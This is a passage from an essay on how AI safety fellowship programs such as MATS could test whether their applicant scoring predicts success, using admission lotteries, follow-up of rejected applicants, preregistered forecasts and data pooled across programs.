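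Many funders have justified lotteries as a way to save reviewers' time. A fellowship could also use one to measure how much the program helps people near the cutoff, by comparing winners with losers. If the program raised the share working in AI safety from 50% to 80%, one lottery among 40 people would have only about an even chance of detecting the rise. Three such lotteries, a year's worth at MATS, would together have a better than 90% chance.

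A narrow lottery can't show whether scores predict performance, though, because everyone in it has nearly the same score. Testing that requires outcomes for people with much lower scores. Vanderbilt got such outcomes by admitting students without looking at their GRE results, and MATS may have a few too. Outside one stream that had its own selection process, 118 people advanced to Stage 3 because a language model had recommended them. Their average composite was 2.25, below the Stage 3 average of 2.46. MATS reports that streams ranked 13 of them. If any became fellows, their later ratings would be especially informative.

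Tracking rejected applicants' later careers would cover the whole range of scores. Cortes and Lawrence located about half of the rejected NeurIPS papers by searching for similar titles by the same author, and the most cited of them had more citations than all but two accepted papers. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* points out that programs would need applicants' consent or another documented legal basis, since people didn't apply to be studied. ML4Good has said it aims to follow up with rejected applicants from its next cohort.

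If rejected applicants with higher composite scores publish or find jobs in the field more often than those with lower scores, that would be good evidence that the composite predicts success. However, some of them will have attended other fellowships, which may have admitted them for the same qualities MATS scored.

Programs also need to record their forecasts before they make decisions. Each reviewer could predict the mentor's rating, with the prediction hidden from the mentor and later reviewers until the program ends so that it doesn't influence the ratings. A commenter on the same audit suggested that programs also publish their definitions of success and their planned analysis in advance, and have someone classify the outcomes without knowing who was admitted. These steps would make it harder to report only the favorable comparisons.

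MATS could start with cohort 10.0, because MATS recorded the composite before streams made their choices. If about 100 empirical fellows have ratings and the true correlation among them is 0.2, MATS would have roughly a 50% chance of detecting it. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists 4 December as the next cohort's planned end date, so MATS may soon have a second set of ratings to add.

Pooling data across programs would help more. With 500 fellows, an observed correlation of 0.2 would have a confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.28, narrow enough to guide decisions. Kairos, which runs SPAR, is testing Talent Commons, a shared database of applicants and participants, with several organizations in the United States. People can see their own records and opt out. Kairos hopes the database will eventually support joint applications and track what happens to people after a program.

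Joint applications could partly solve the problem of missing outcomes, because one program may admit an applicant whom another rejected. If ERA admitted someone whom MATS had scored poorly, her ERA mentor's rating would show how a person with a low MATS score performs. This would work only if programs used the same rating questions. A hiring manager who commented on the audit warned that even members of one panel can give the same score for different reasons, and suggested that panel members each write down what they are scoring and compare notes before the next round.
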